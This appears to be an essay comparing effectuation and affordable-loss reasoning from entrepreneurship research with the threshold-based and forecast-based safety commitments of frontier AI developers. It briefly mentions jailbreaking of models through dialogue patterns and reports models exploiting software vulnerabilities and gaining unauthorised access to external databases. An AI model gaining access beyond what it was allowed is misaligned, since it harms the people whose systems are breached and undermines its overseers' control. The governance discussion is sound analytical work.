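# Effectuation and predictive planning in AI developers' safety commitments

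## What do AI developers promise about safety, and what makes it hard to plan?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. The best-known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, these companies and several others have promised to have protections ready before their models can do certain kinds of serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The models did not yet exist when the companies made these promises, and the companies did not know when the dangerous abilities would arrive or exactly what form they would take. Some of the promises depend on a trigger, meaning that a particular protection must be in place once a model can do a particular thing. Others depend on a forecast or a date.

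AI developers usually set out their safety promises in a safety framework, a published policy for managing severe risks. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A framework is like a town's written flood plan, which requires the flood gates to be shut when the river reaches four metres at the bridge. The four-metre mark is like a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Reading the gauge is like a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, which the developer uses to judge whether the model has reached a threshold. The gates are like a safeguard, which is any measure that reduces risk, such as a filter on dangerous requests or protection of the model against theft. A town cannot shut gates it has not built, so a safeguard's lead time, the time it takes to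 build once work begins, also matters.

Safety frameworks spread quickly after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to write their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed six signatories that had published nothing, among them Mistral and Zhipu. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, still counted twelve frameworks in March 2026 and noted that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had built on them.

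The twelve documents promise different things. METR found safeguards on deployment in all of them, but capability thresholds in only nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Companies also revise their policies. The index in METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4, including a substantial rewrite in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had fuller frameworks than before, but judged that these had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

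### One danger, two kinds of plan

A promise with a trigger is usually called an if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the definition: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." An important second clause requires the developer to delay deployment, or development itself, until the mitigations are ready. Karnofsky is an advocate of these commitments as well as an analyst. He helped METR work out the idea in 2023 and later led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

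Karnofsky's worked example starts from a threat. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and very few of those want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make that knowledge available to anyone who could use the model. This threat is a hypothesis that depends on more than AI, because tight controls on materials (DNA synthesis, for instance) might stop a well-advised amateur anyway.

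The threshold defines the threat in terms a developer could in principle check. Karnofsky calls it a "tripwire" and sets it at the point where a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the paper's notes, this person has a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a "substantial chance" might be anything above 10 percent.

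This is hard to test directly because nobody will run the ideal experiment, which would give such people the model, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group. A developer can instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that use a harmless substitute. It can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, to learn which steps defeat beginners and where advice helps most. Asking the model questions about biology and chemistry costs much less. These cheaper tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but passing them is only weak evidence that a model has reached it. A developer may therefore leave a buffer and act when results suggest that the threshold is near.

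The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice. It must also store the model so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Both safeguards are needed, since anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot manage both should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky thinks that in practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, before the model can give such advice.

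OpenAI's framework adapts the scheme. In the version that METR excerpts, the "High" biological threshold covers meaningfully helping novices create known threats, and OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches it. The "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. For a model at that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

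A forecast-based plan for the same danger bases its safeguards and dates on a prediction of when the capability will arrive. The Carnegie Endowment paper outlines the start of such a plan, in which a company might write, "We expect AI models with the tripwire capabilities in N years", and so the teams responsible for filters and security would need enough people to finish their work by then.

Suppose a hypothetical developer expects the capability in 24 months and needs 18 months to build adequate security, so it schedules the work to begin in month 6. If the capability arrives in month 12 instead, the security is still a year from completion. A plan that consists only of the forecast doesn't cover this case, so the developer may continue anyway. Under an if-then commitment, it would have to stop for the remaining 12 months. If the capability takes five years, the forecast-based plan will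 have produced the security three years before this danger requires it.

An if-then commitment requires the safeguard to be in place before the dangerous model, but sets no date. A forecast-based plan sets a date, and the safeguard comes first only if the forecast is right. The two approaches can be combined. Without a forecast, a developer with an if-then commitment might start work on the safeguard only when it reached the threshold, and would then face the full 18-month delay. Even the bad forecast above cut that delay to 12 months. Karnofsky presents forecasting as a way to prepare to keep the commitment.

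Choosing thresholds also requires prediction. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes that a good threshold should mark a capability that might emerge fairly soon, which is itself a loose forecast, and concedes that predicting what models will do and when is "a fraught exercise". Another criterion is that the safeguard should be hard to provide. If a cheap, quick measure would remove the danger, a developer can adopt it as soon as the danger looks plausible, without an elaborate promise. If-then commitments are therefore left with the cases where safeguards are slow or expensive to put in place, which are also the cases where a developer would most like to know in advance when the capability will arrive.

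### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

How much a developer can rely on a forecast depends on whether it faces risk or uncertainty, a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight's "risk" is measurable because we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with insurance. His "uncertainty", now often called Knightian uncertainty by economists, is unmeasurable, usually because the situation is so nearly unique that there are no similar cases to count. A town can use a century of gauge readings to work out how often its river passes four metres, but developers have no comparable record for the first AI model able to coach an amateur through making a weapon.

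People still put odds on such things. Knight observed that we express our confidence in an opinion as so many successes in so many trials, then treat it like any other probability. A researcher does this by giving a capability a 30 percent chance of arriving within two years. The number may be a sensible summary of what the researcher believes, but it does not turn uncertainty into risk. Knight did not treat the boundary between the two as absolute. One person's judgments, taken together, show some regularity, so an estimate from a forecaster with a long record has more support than an estimate from a forecaster without one.

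In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define deep uncertainty as when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the models that describe how the main forces interact, the probabilities of the key variables, and how to value the possible outcomes. Their example was global sustainable development over a century. AI developers plan over months and years, but the definition does not depend on the time horizon.

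All three disagreements turn up in AI. The disagreement about models appears in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject a view they attribute to many AI chief executives, that superintelligence will remove whatever slows its effects on society. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast those effects arrive, and would put far more effort into society's resilience. People holding these two views could look at the same evaluation result and disagree about how much harm would follow. On a smaller scale, Karnofsky leaves fraud off the list of candidate thresholds partly because of an assumption about how banks behave, that early incidents might push them into better detection before the losses grew very large.

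Somebody has to make a value judgment about how much harm justifies how much delay. Karnofsky looks for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion, and weighs them against the benefits lost by holding back useful applications. Other figures would also be reasonable, and better forecasting would not settle which to use.

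A policy tuned to one best guess may fail when something surprising happens, so Lempert and colleagues recommend robust strategies, which do reasonably well across many plausible futures and often change as information comes in. An if-then commitment is partly robust because the response waits for evidence. But it is robust only to surprises about timing, because someone has to write down the dangerous capability beforehand. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that most companies score near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

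### What a developer does not know

The most obvious unknown is when a capability will arrive, and governments face it as well as developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's AI law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting may leave society exposed. In 2024 Karnofsky wrote that even the best models seemed far from every proposed threshold. By November 2026 Singer, Ziosi and colleagues were reporting that models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and had gained unauthorised access to external databases, but they still wrote of "profound uncertainty" about where AI was heading and how fast.

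A developer also cannot be sure that its tests will reveal a capability the model already has. A model that fails under one set of prompts may succeed with better prompts, further training or extra tools, and people may discover those improvements only after release. Tests can also overstate a model's ability, for example when it reproduces answers from its training data. Karnofsky suggests keeping "limit evals" in reserve, which are the hardest relevant tests that anyone could practically run. In one such test, the model would guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passed a limit eval, no practical test could provide reassurance, and the developer should arguably act as though the capability were present. Even so, the Carnegie Endowment paper accepts that it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely.

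This second unknown matters more for an if-then commitment than for a forecast-based plan, because a developer that relies on a trigger doesn't need to predict when it will be met but does need to recognise when it has been.

Both kinds of plan need safeguards that work, and the developer may have to wait for research as much as for construction. When Karnofsky wrote, users could "jailbreak" the leading models by using certain patterns of dialogue to get them to break their own rules. Making models refuse reliably was an open problem, with no guarantee of when it would be solved. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data instead would also be hard, because a developer would struggle to find all of it, might damage the model's general grasp of biology, and would have to finish before an expensive training run began. Security is hard for a different reason, which is that one weak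 link can undo many strong ones. The 18-month lead time in the invented example assumes that the developer already knows how to build what it needs.

A developer that delays its model while a less careful company presses on puts itself at a disadvantage, and the other company may create the danger anyway. The Carnegie Endowment paper therefore allows for an escape clause, a provision that lets a developer relax its commitment, usually because a rival is not bound by a similar one. Williams and Freund describe the situation as a collective action problem, and it was Anthropic's main stated reason for the February 2026 rewrite. Rivals are hard to plan around because they respond to what the developer does. Joint pledges are one way to reduce this uncertainty. Six companies signed a White House commitment on internal controls and independent audits in September 2026, as Duball reported in *White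 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December, several leading developers agreed to ten general principles drawn up in Britain, as LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

Founders of new companies face a milder version of this problem. They often have no past cases to estimate the odds from, and their own actions change the market they are trying to predict. *Effectuation* (Sarasvathy, 2024) describes how expert entrepreneurs cope with techniques that rely on control and make little use of prediction. No publication appears to have applied effectuation to AI developers' safety commitments, so the analysis here is original.

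## What is effectuation, and how does affordable-loss reasoning work?

Saras Sarasvathy developed the theory of effectuation from doctoral research under Herbert Simon, who studied how people decide with limited information and time. She later spent 22 years at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, according to the school's *How Saras Sarasvathy Rewrote the Rules of Entrepreneurship* (2026).

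For the original study, Sarasvathy looked for people who had spent at least ten years full-time starting and running several ventures, including at least one public company. She gave them ten decisions about an imaginary start-up and recorded them as they thought aloud. She recalls noticing by about the third recording that they dismissed market research, and eventually concluding that they distrusted all predictive information. One advised against believing anyone's forecasts, even people's forecasts of their own behaviour.

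*Causation and Effectuation* (Sarasvathy, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of reasoning. In causal reasoning, a person takes a particular effect as given and chooses among the means of producing it, while in effectuation they take a set of means as given and choose among the effects those means could produce. Causal reasoning relies on prediction, because choosing the best means requires estimating what each would lead to. Effectuation relies on control over the means.

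### One restaurant, two ways to start it

The 2001 article illustrates the distinction with an imaginary Indian restaurant, Curry in a Hurry, and the textbook *Effectual Entrepreneurship, Third Edition* still uses the example. A founder who reasons causally starts with the goal of opening the restaurant. She researches the restaurant trade in her city, chooses a location, divides the market into segments, and picks those with the best estimated return. Then she designs a restaurant to suit those customers, raises the money, hires a team and opens. Most of these steps depend on earlier estimates. If she has misjudged how many office workers want curry at lunchtime, she may also have the wrong location, the wrong menu and too large a loan.

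The effectual version begins with the founder, a good Indian cook with very little money. In Sarasvathy's example, the founder might ask friends who work downtown to let her bring in food for their colleagues to try. If some of them sign up for a regular lunch service, she can cook at home and deliver the meals, and eventually she may save enough to rent premises. She might also discover that her customers enjoy her conversation more than her cooking. She could then drop the lunches, write a book, and end up as a motivational speaker.

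A founder whose goal was a restaurant would see the speaking career as a failed plan, but for the effectual founder it is one of several businesses her means could have produced, and she did not have to foresee it. She still makes some predictions, such as that her friends will say yes and that office workers will eat lunch. But she can check these small guesses within a week for the cost of some ingredients, whereas the causal founder learns whether her main estimate was right only after she has opened.

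### The five principles

Sarasvathy sums up the experts' habits in five principles. One of them, "bird-in-hand", means starting with the means you have, which she sorts into who you are, what you know and whom you know. Sarasvathy, Kumar and colleagues describe this as asking "What can I do?" instead of "What should I do?" (*An Effectual Approach to International Entrepreneurship*, 2014).

"Affordable loss" means limiting what you put into a venture to what you can afford to lose, instead of calculating what you expect to gain. A cook, for example, might risk a week's ingredients because she could throw the food away and still pay her rent.

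The "crazy quilt" principle is to build the venture with anyone who commits real resources to it. It is named after a patchwork sewn from whatever scraps people have. A causal founder works out which partners the plan needs and goes after them, whereas an effectual founder talks to many people and lets the partners select themselves. Those who join help decide what the venture becomes. If the first person to join owns a van, the cook's business may become a delivery business.

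"Lemonade", from the saying about life giving you lemons, means making use of surprises. The cook does this when she notices that people come for the conversation. "Pilot-in-the-plane" means controlling what you can, on the view that people's actions, not just trends, shape the future. It began as the logic behind the other four principles, and Sarasvathy made it the fifth principle in 2008.

The principles work together as a cycle. The founder takes stock of her means, considers what she could do with them, rules out anything that could lose more money than she can afford, and starts talking to people. Each person who joins brings new means, which widen what the venture can do, along with wishes and conditions, which narrow what it is trying to do. After enough rounds, the venture has resources and a definite goal, although nobody chose that goal at the start. The venture may also fail,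 but Sarasvathy claims that failure will then have cost little, because no one put in more than they could afford to lose.

### Control in place of prediction

Effectuation is based on the idea that to the extent we can control the future, we do not need to predict it, whereas most planning relies on prediction as the means of control. In Sarasvathy's example, someone with an accurate forecast can stay dry by going out at the right time, but someone who always carries an umbrella can ignore the forecast.

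A person who carries an umbrella can do without a forecast of this afternoon's weather, but she must still know that rain is possible and that umbrellas keep it off. One could argue that relying on this knowledge already involves prediction. Sarasvathy accepts that knowledge about the past and present remains valid and useful, including scientific knowledge that researchers have tested by prediction. The umbrella gives its owner some control over whether she gets wet but none over the rain, and it works only if she has identified the danger correctly.

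Sarasvathy refines Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty with three urns. An urn of fifty green balls and fifty red ones is a case of risk. If the urn holds an unknown mixture of balls, we can estimate the mixture by drawing repeatedly, so prediction still works but takes time and money. If it holds random objects of every kind, we can't learn what is left by drawing more. Sarasvathy reserves the term "Knightian uncertainty" for the urn of random objects, though economists often apply it to the unknown mixture as well. In her account, founders also have difficulty because their own goals are often vague and they cannot tell in advance which information will be relevant.

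A founder can mistake an unpredictable situation for a predictable one, or the reverse. Sarasvathy reports that expert entrepreneurs choose in advance which mistake they would rather make, much as a court that presumes innocence would rather free a guilty person than jail an innocent one. When in doubt, they treat the future as unpredictable. One entrepreneur explained that wrongly trusting a forecast tends to be expensive, while someone who wrongly distrusts one soon finds out. The same entrepreneur was happy to leave predictable markets to smarter people with more money. This policy is sensible when wrongly trusting a forecast is the worse mistake, but in a different field it could be worse to wrongly distrust one.

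Prediction and control are not opposites, however. In 2006 Wiltbank, Dew, Read and Sarasvathy set them out as two separate dimensions of strategy, which gives four combinations. They called these planning, adaptive, visionary and transformative. Sarasvathy now calls the planning approach "causal" and the transformative one "effectual". Here are the four as they might apply to the restaurant:

| | Less emphasis on control | More emphasis on control |
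|---|---|---|
| **More emphasis on prediction** | Planning (causal): estimate the demand for curry in each district and open where it is highest | Visionary: foresee a city that eats curry for lunch and build the chain that makes it happen |
| **Less emphasis on prediction** | Adaptive: change the menu every week according to what sold | Transformative (effectual): build whatever business the cook, her customers and her partners can make together |

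A founder can both predict and control, as the visionary founder does. The positions also describe what founders believe about their situation beforehand, and those beliefs may turn out to be wrong.

*Causation and Effectuation* presents causal and effectual reasoning as two packages of principles, but some critics would rather separate the parts. *The Nature of the Entrepreneurial Process* (2012) identifies six dimensions on which the two models differ. It argues that these dimensions are independent of one another, so researchers would learn more by studying them than by studying the models. On this view, a founder could start from a fixed goal, as a causal reasoner does, and still refuse to stake more than she can afford to lose. Sarasvathy and her colleagues agree at least about affordable loss, noting that people can use it causally as well as effectually. A 2009 paper on the principle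 gives the example of someone buying a McDonald's franchise. The business is about as predictable as a new business can be, but the buyer can still work out the worst case and look for ways to make it less bad.

### How a person sets an affordable loss

*Affordable Loss* (Dew, Sarasvathy and colleagues, 2009) is the fullest account of the affordable-loss rule. It concerns the "plunge decision" of whether to leave a job and start a company. A would-be founder using standard investment analysis might reason that the company needs $2 million and two years to break even, and that she has $250,000, so she must raise $1.75 million before she can begin. Using affordable loss, she might reason that she has always wanted to be her own boss and can spare two years and $250,000 to try it. In the worst case, she will lose the money and be looking for a job in two years. She then designs a company around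 what she has and what other people offer, which may or may not include the $1.75 million.

The founder sets the limit by judging how much she can afford to lose and how much she is willing to lose on this venture. Suppose the cook has $90,000 in savings. She regards $50,000 of it as her pension and $20,000 as her children's college fund, so she can afford to lose the remaining $20,000. She might stake only half of that on her first idea, to leave enough for a second attempt, or she might care enough about this idea to stake all $20,000.

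Dew and colleagues explain the first judgment using the economist Richard Thaler's idea of mental accounting. People sort their money into mental accounts and treat a dollar in one differently from a dollar in another. A founder may refuse to risk a house or pension but be willing to risk an inheritance. Fred Smith put a $2 million inheritance into starting FedEx, along with $2 million of his sister's. Dew and colleagues also propose that founders will risk more when they pay by credit card or with a flexible family loan, because the payment feels distant from the decision, and that they will give up time more readily than money.

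The paper offers these as propositions for other researchers to test. If they are right, a person's limit can change even when their ability to bear the loss does not. The cook, for example, could raise hers from $20,000 to $30,000 by putting the extra on a credit card.

Dew and colleagues also give a version of the rule for use in teaching. The founder works out what she can afford to lose, and then how much of it she is willing to lose on the steps she has in mind. She takes those steps only if they seem worth taking even if she loses all the money. Finally, she looks for ways to bring the cash cost as close to zero as possible.

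A founder can set an affordable loss without estimating her chance of success. To estimate a return, she would need information about customers, suppliers, competitors and the cost of finance, most of it about the future. To set an affordable loss, she needs to know only her own finances and how she would cope with the worst case. She can know both today, and neither changes if the chance of success is 10 percent instead of 50.

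She does have to know the most she could lose. Dew and colleagues assume this is whatever she invests, which is often reasonable. They cite the economist George Shackle, who observed in 1966 that an entrepreneur can choose the kind and size of a business so that the greatest possible loss is one he can afford. But if the cook gives forty office workers food poisoning, she could lose far more than the price of the ingredients. Insurance or a limited company would cap her loss. Without either, she would be back to predicting how likely such an accident is and how much it would cost.

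### A worked example

Suppose the cook has set her limit at $20,000 and has two options. She could open a full restaurant for $200,000. A consultant forecasts a 50 percent chance that the business will be worth $600,000 and a 50 percent chance that it will be worth nothing. Or she could spend $15,000 on a three-month trial of the lunch service. Nobody has any idea what the trial would lead to.

A founder who maximises expected return multiplies each outcome by its probability and subtracts the cost. For the restaurant, this gives 0.5 × $600,000 − $200,000, an expected gain of $100,000. She cannot do the same calculation for the trial without making up the numbers, so she will probably choose the restaurant. Dew and colleagues argue that a truly new project always loses this kind of comparison, because its gains are the hardest to estimate. The result also depends heavily on the forecast.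 If the real chance of success is 30 percent rather than 50, the expected gain of $100,000 becomes an expected loss of $20,000.

Under affordable-loss reasoning, the cook checks whether the most she could lose on each option is within her limit. The restaurant could cost her $200,000, so she turns it down, and would do so even if the consultant put the chance of success at 99 percent. The trial could cost her $15,000, which is within her limit. She still has to decide whether it's worth that much to her even if nothing comes of it, perhaps because she would learn the trade or has always wanted to try. If she can borrow a kitchen and cut the cost of each trial to $6,000, she can afford three.

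She may still be able to open the restaurant, because the limit applies to her own stake and not to the size of the business. If nine partners each put in $20,000 that they can afford to lose, the ten of them have the $200,000. If she instead borrows the missing $180,000 on her own guarantee, she could lose the full $200,000, and the restaurant still fails the test.

Real options analysis can look very similar, because it also favours small first steps. It treats the cost of the trial as the price of an option to open the restaurant later, with better information. Suppose the trial would show for certain whether the restaurant would succeed. Half the time the cook would go ahead and gain $400,000, and otherwise she would stop. Her expected gain is 0.5 × $400,000 − $15,000, or $185,000, which is more than she could expect to gain by opening the restaurant straight away.

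So both methods favour the trial, but the analyst needed the consultant's forecast to reach that conclusion. The methods would disagree if the trial cost $40,000. The expected gain would be $160,000, still better than opening at once, so the analyst would recommend the trial. The cook would refuse, because $40,000 is twice what she can afford to lose.

The methods also differ in how they treat the opportunity. Dew and colleagues take up a criticism by the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that, in options analysis, a firm buys access to an opportunity that already exists. The analyst sees the trial as a way to find out whether the restaurant is a good idea, while the effectual cook expects that the trial may change which business she is building.

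Affordable loss is also different from minimising the worst case, often called minimax. A founder who follows minimax picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. If she has a secure job, she'll keep it, since she then loses nothing. If she must run a trial, she'll run the cheapest one. The cook treats every option within her limit as acceptable and chooses among them for other reasons. She tries to minimise the loss only after she has decided what to do, when she looks for a free kitchen.

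Those other reasons matter a great deal because the affordable-loss test doesn't rank the options that pass it. A hopeless trial costing $15,000 passes as easily as a brilliant one. The limit also has to cover the whole series of trials, because if the cook applied the test afresh to each new idea, she could run five affordable trials and lose $75,000.

Dew and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. They expect people who use the rule to start more companies than an expected-return calculation would justify, including some with negative expected value. They also expect these founders to invest too little in the companies that succeed, and therefore to sometimes miss a very large gain in a market that grows quickly and needs a lot of money early. In return, each failure should cost less, particularly when it comes from an unpredicted shock, but whether the tradeoff is worthwhile overall is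 an empirical question.

### Two meanings of "commitment"

In effectuation, a partner commits by putting in a stake now. Suppose an office manager tells the cook that the staff will probably order lunch every day next month. Even if the manager is sincere, the cook has only a prediction. If the manager pays for the month in advance, the cook can buy ingredients with the money whether or not the manager stays enthusiastic. Sarasvathy and colleagues call this having "skin in the game", and they count a relationship as an effectual partnership only if both sides share the venture's risk and benefit from its success.

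A stake does not oblige the partner to do anything later, so the manager who has paid for one month has not promised to pay for the next. Sarasvathy says that everyone in the process can leave when they reach their affordable loss.

In ordinary speech, a commitment is more often a promise about later conduct, and AI developers' if-then commitments are promises of this kind. Someone may make a promise without giving anything up at the time, so other people have to predict whether that person will keep it. The entrepreneur in Sarasvathy's study advised against believing this kind of prediction.

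Effectuation does include one promise of this kind, which founders make to themselves. Dew and colleagues describe a founder who decides that her affordable loss is $200,000 and two years of her life. She accepts that she may lose that much and commits to stopping when it is gone. Dew and colleagues add that the argument still holds if she firmly commits only to seriously considering whether to quit.

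She needs this promise because people find it hard to abandon a failing project, a tendency psychologists call escalation of commitment. An investor who has lost a great deal keeps hoping for the original gain and puts in more money. Dew and colleagues predict that founders who use affordable loss will be less prone to this, because they focus on what they could lose and have decided in advance when to stop.

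Dew and colleagues' main example shows how hard that can be. Tom Fatjo, an accountant in Houston, borrowed $7,000 for a truck in 1970 and collected his neighbours' rubbish before work each morning. One sleepless night, close to giving up, he steadied himself by remembering his commitment to succeed "whatever it takes". Fatjo went on to build a billion-dollar waste company. But a commitment to do whatever it takes has no limit, and they warn that the same fervour can lead to financial ruin.

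In their account, founders keep to their limits mostly because people feel guilt and shame when they break promises to themselves. The cook could make her limit firmer by putting $20,000 into a separate company account and leaving herself no way to borrow more. The business would then stop when the account was empty, however she felt by then. If she could still draw on her pension, the limit would depend on her keeping her promise.

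## Does effectual reasoning do better than prediction where it has been tested?

In most surveys, companies whose founders report effectual habits tend to do better than others, but so do companies whose founders plan. No large experiment appears to have compared founders taught effectuation with founders taught prediction. In the best experiments on how founders reason, founders were taught to predict more carefully, and on the whole this helped.

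### How expert founders think

Sarasvathy's original study covered 27 expert entrepreneurs, more than 63 percent of whom used effectuation more than 75 percent of the time, according to an abstract in the *Effectuation Publications Library*. To find out whether this was unusual, she and her colleagues later compared the experts with 37 MBA students. *Effectual entrepreneurial expertise* (Sarasvathy, Dew and colleagues, 2007) reports that 89 percent of the experts used effectuation more often than causal reasoning, while 81 percent of the students used causal reasoning more often.

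Dew, Read and colleagues (2009), in *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making*, describe the comparison in more detail. The experts and students had to find a market for an imaginary game about entrepreneurship. They first explained how they would learn about customers and competitors, then received market research and chose which customers to pursue. About half of the experts (the article gives both 14 and 15) said they did not believe the research figures, compared with two or three of the students. The experts did not rely on gut feeling instead, which both groups rarely mentioned. One expert said he would learn about the market by trying to sell the product before starting production.

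The experts also talked much more about money. Of the 27, 24 mentioned the cost of an option or the funds available, for a total of 108 mentions. Among the 37 students, 16 did, for a total of 27. Dew and colleagues count this as evidence of affordable-loss reasoning. The evidence is weak, though, because a founder who calculates expected returns also needs to know costs, and one who worries about expense has not necessarily set a limit on losses.

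The students were much younger than the experts, most had never started a company, and on average they had spent eleven years in large organisations. Dew and colleagues suspect that business school taught the students to rely on forecasts. In *Microfoundations for New Market Creation*, Dew, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated the exercise with expert managers and again reported differences from the expert entrepreneurs, so inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

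Survivorship bias is a more serious problem. The researchers picked their experts from a list of America's most successful entrepreneurs and the winners of a national award, and every expert had taken a company public. The study included no failed founders, so it cannot rule out that 89 percent of them also reason effectually, in which case the habit would be unrelated to success.

Defenders reply that research on expertise has to start with people who perform well, as research on chess starts with masters. These experts had also founded seven companies on average, which makes pure luck less plausible. Selection could still explain why they were unusually careful about cost. Picking winners usually favours people who took huge gambles, since the gamblers who lost are left out, but people who lose everything on their first company rarely start six more. A sample of repeat founders will therefore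 contain many who limited their losses, even if doing so made none of their companies more likely to succeed.

### Do effectual founders and investors get better results?

Angel investors put their own money into very young companies. Their records include many failures, so studying them avoids part of the survivorship problem. *Prediction and control under uncertainty* (Wiltbank, Read and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 121 American angel investors who had made 1,038 investments. Of the 414 investments that had ended, 64 percent had lost money and 20 percent had returned more than 100 percent a year.

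Each investor read about an imaginary software venture and rated 14 ways of developing it. Six relied on prediction, such as basing strategy on forecasts, and eight on control, such as basing it on the means available. Investors who favoured control had fewer losing investments, but not significantly fewer very large successes. Those who favoured prediction invested larger sums, but did not have significantly more losses or large successes. Wiltbank and colleagues had also expected investors who favoured control to make smaller investments, in line with affordable loss, but found no sign of this.

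The result on losses comes from only 70 investors and has at least two other possible explanations. The investors filled in the survey after making their investments, so past success may have given them a sense of control. One statement they rated was that their expertise let them influence an uncertain situation. The analysis also didn't adjust for how many of each person's investments had ended, only for how many they had made. An investor whose companies are mostly still running will have few losses to report. This might also help explain why investors who concentrated on very early ventures had fewer losses, which surprised Wiltbank and colleagues.

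*A meta-analytic review of effectuation and venture performance* (Read, Song and Smit, 2009) combined published data on 9,897 new ventures. It linked three effectual principles to better performance: starting from available means, working with partners and making use of surprises. The estimate for a fourth, affordable loss, was negative but not statistically significant.

However, as Perry, Chandler and Markova (2012) point out in *Entrepreneurial Effectuation*, the 48 underlying studies had probably not set out to measure effectuation. Read and colleagues relabelled variables that other researchers had collected. A founder's "means", for example, included years of experience in the industry and the size of the founder's network, which would also help a causal founder. The cook who knows a hundred restaurant owners can use those contacts to start a lunch service without a plan, or to forecast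 demand much more accurately.

The sociological critique of effectuation bears on the same result. Kitching and Rouse (2020), in *Contesting Effectuation Theory*, argue that the theory explains new ventures too much by how founders reason and too little by the social conditions they reason in. On this view, a founder with rich friends may succeed because of those friends rather than because of how the founder reasons. A defender can answer that effectuation already allows for unequal means, since it begins with who people are and whom they know, but this does not help a researcher distinguish between the benefit of reasoning from one's means and the benefit of having more of them.

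### What the surveys measure

Perry and colleagues found 29 articles mainly about effectuation, of which only 13 presented data, and many of the published studies had fewer than 90 participants. Progress was slow partly because researchers had no agreed way to measure effectuation. In *Causation and effectuation processes*, Chandler, Mumford and colleagues (2009) developed a questionnaire and tested it on two samples of entrepreneurs in young firms. Founders who reported one causal habit tended to report the others. The answers about effectuation fell into four groups: experimentation, affordable loss, flexibility and advance commitments from partners. Advance commitments were also associated with causal reasoning.

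Chandler and colleagues proposed treating effectuation as a bundle whose parts need not occur together, much as an index of social status can combine income and education. A founder with a strict loss limit and no partners could therefore get the same effectuation score as a founder with many partners and no limit. Treating effectuation as a bundle makes the overall score easier to defend, but we may learn little about any one principle from a good result for effectuation as a whole.

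Affordable loss is the principle with the most obvious use in a safety plan, but the findings on it disagree. The 2009 result was null, while a later survey of 685 small businesses linked affordable loss and flexibility to better performance, and experimentation and advance commitments to worse performance. Bai, Wu and Chetty (2026), in *The impact of effectuation on international diversity and performance of SMEs*, found that among smaller companies that do business abroad, those that relied less on prediction performed better, and that their use of affordable loss statistically mediated the benefit.

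Most of this research also relies on entrepreneurs' own accounts of how they decide. A 2025 study by Koller and colleagues, summarised in SSES Learning Lab's *Stop Asking Entrepreneurs*, instead used a test made up of decisions. The researchers gave it to 176 British entrepreneurs and followed up 93, and the test predicted how their ventures turned out. The test is a better measure than entrepreneurs' own accounts, but the study cannot show that learning to reason differently would have changed the outcome.

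### Newer results, and the case for combining the two

The recent meta-analyses mostly favour effectuation, but they don't count against planning. *The effectiveness of effectuation* (Chen, Liu and Chen, 2021) found a generally positive link between effectuation and performance, which was stronger in older firms, high-tech industries and emerging economies. The result for older firms fits slightly poorly with a theory about starting companies. *The impact of decision-making styles* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combined 31 studies covering 11,600 cases. It found that both effectuation and causal reasoning were associated with better performance, and that the link was slightly stronger for effectuation.

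The newest meta-analysis, *Effectuation and Causation Decision-Making*, found an overall effect of −0.03 (p = 0.82), statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its search returned 8,696 articles, but only 12 studies had complete enough data to include. That is too few to overturn the larger reviews, but its disagreement with them suggests that the answer depends heavily on which studies a reviewer includes.

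Founders can use both styles. Smolka, Verheul and colleagues (2016), in *Get It Together!*, surveyed 1,453 entrepreneurs and found that both styles helped and combining them helped more. In *Striking the balance* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), neither style was enough on its own for high performance in small and medium-sized firms, and the combinations that worked depended on the firm's stage of development. Capable founders may simply do more of everything, including planning, experimenting and finding partners. If so, a less capable founder would gain little by copying them.

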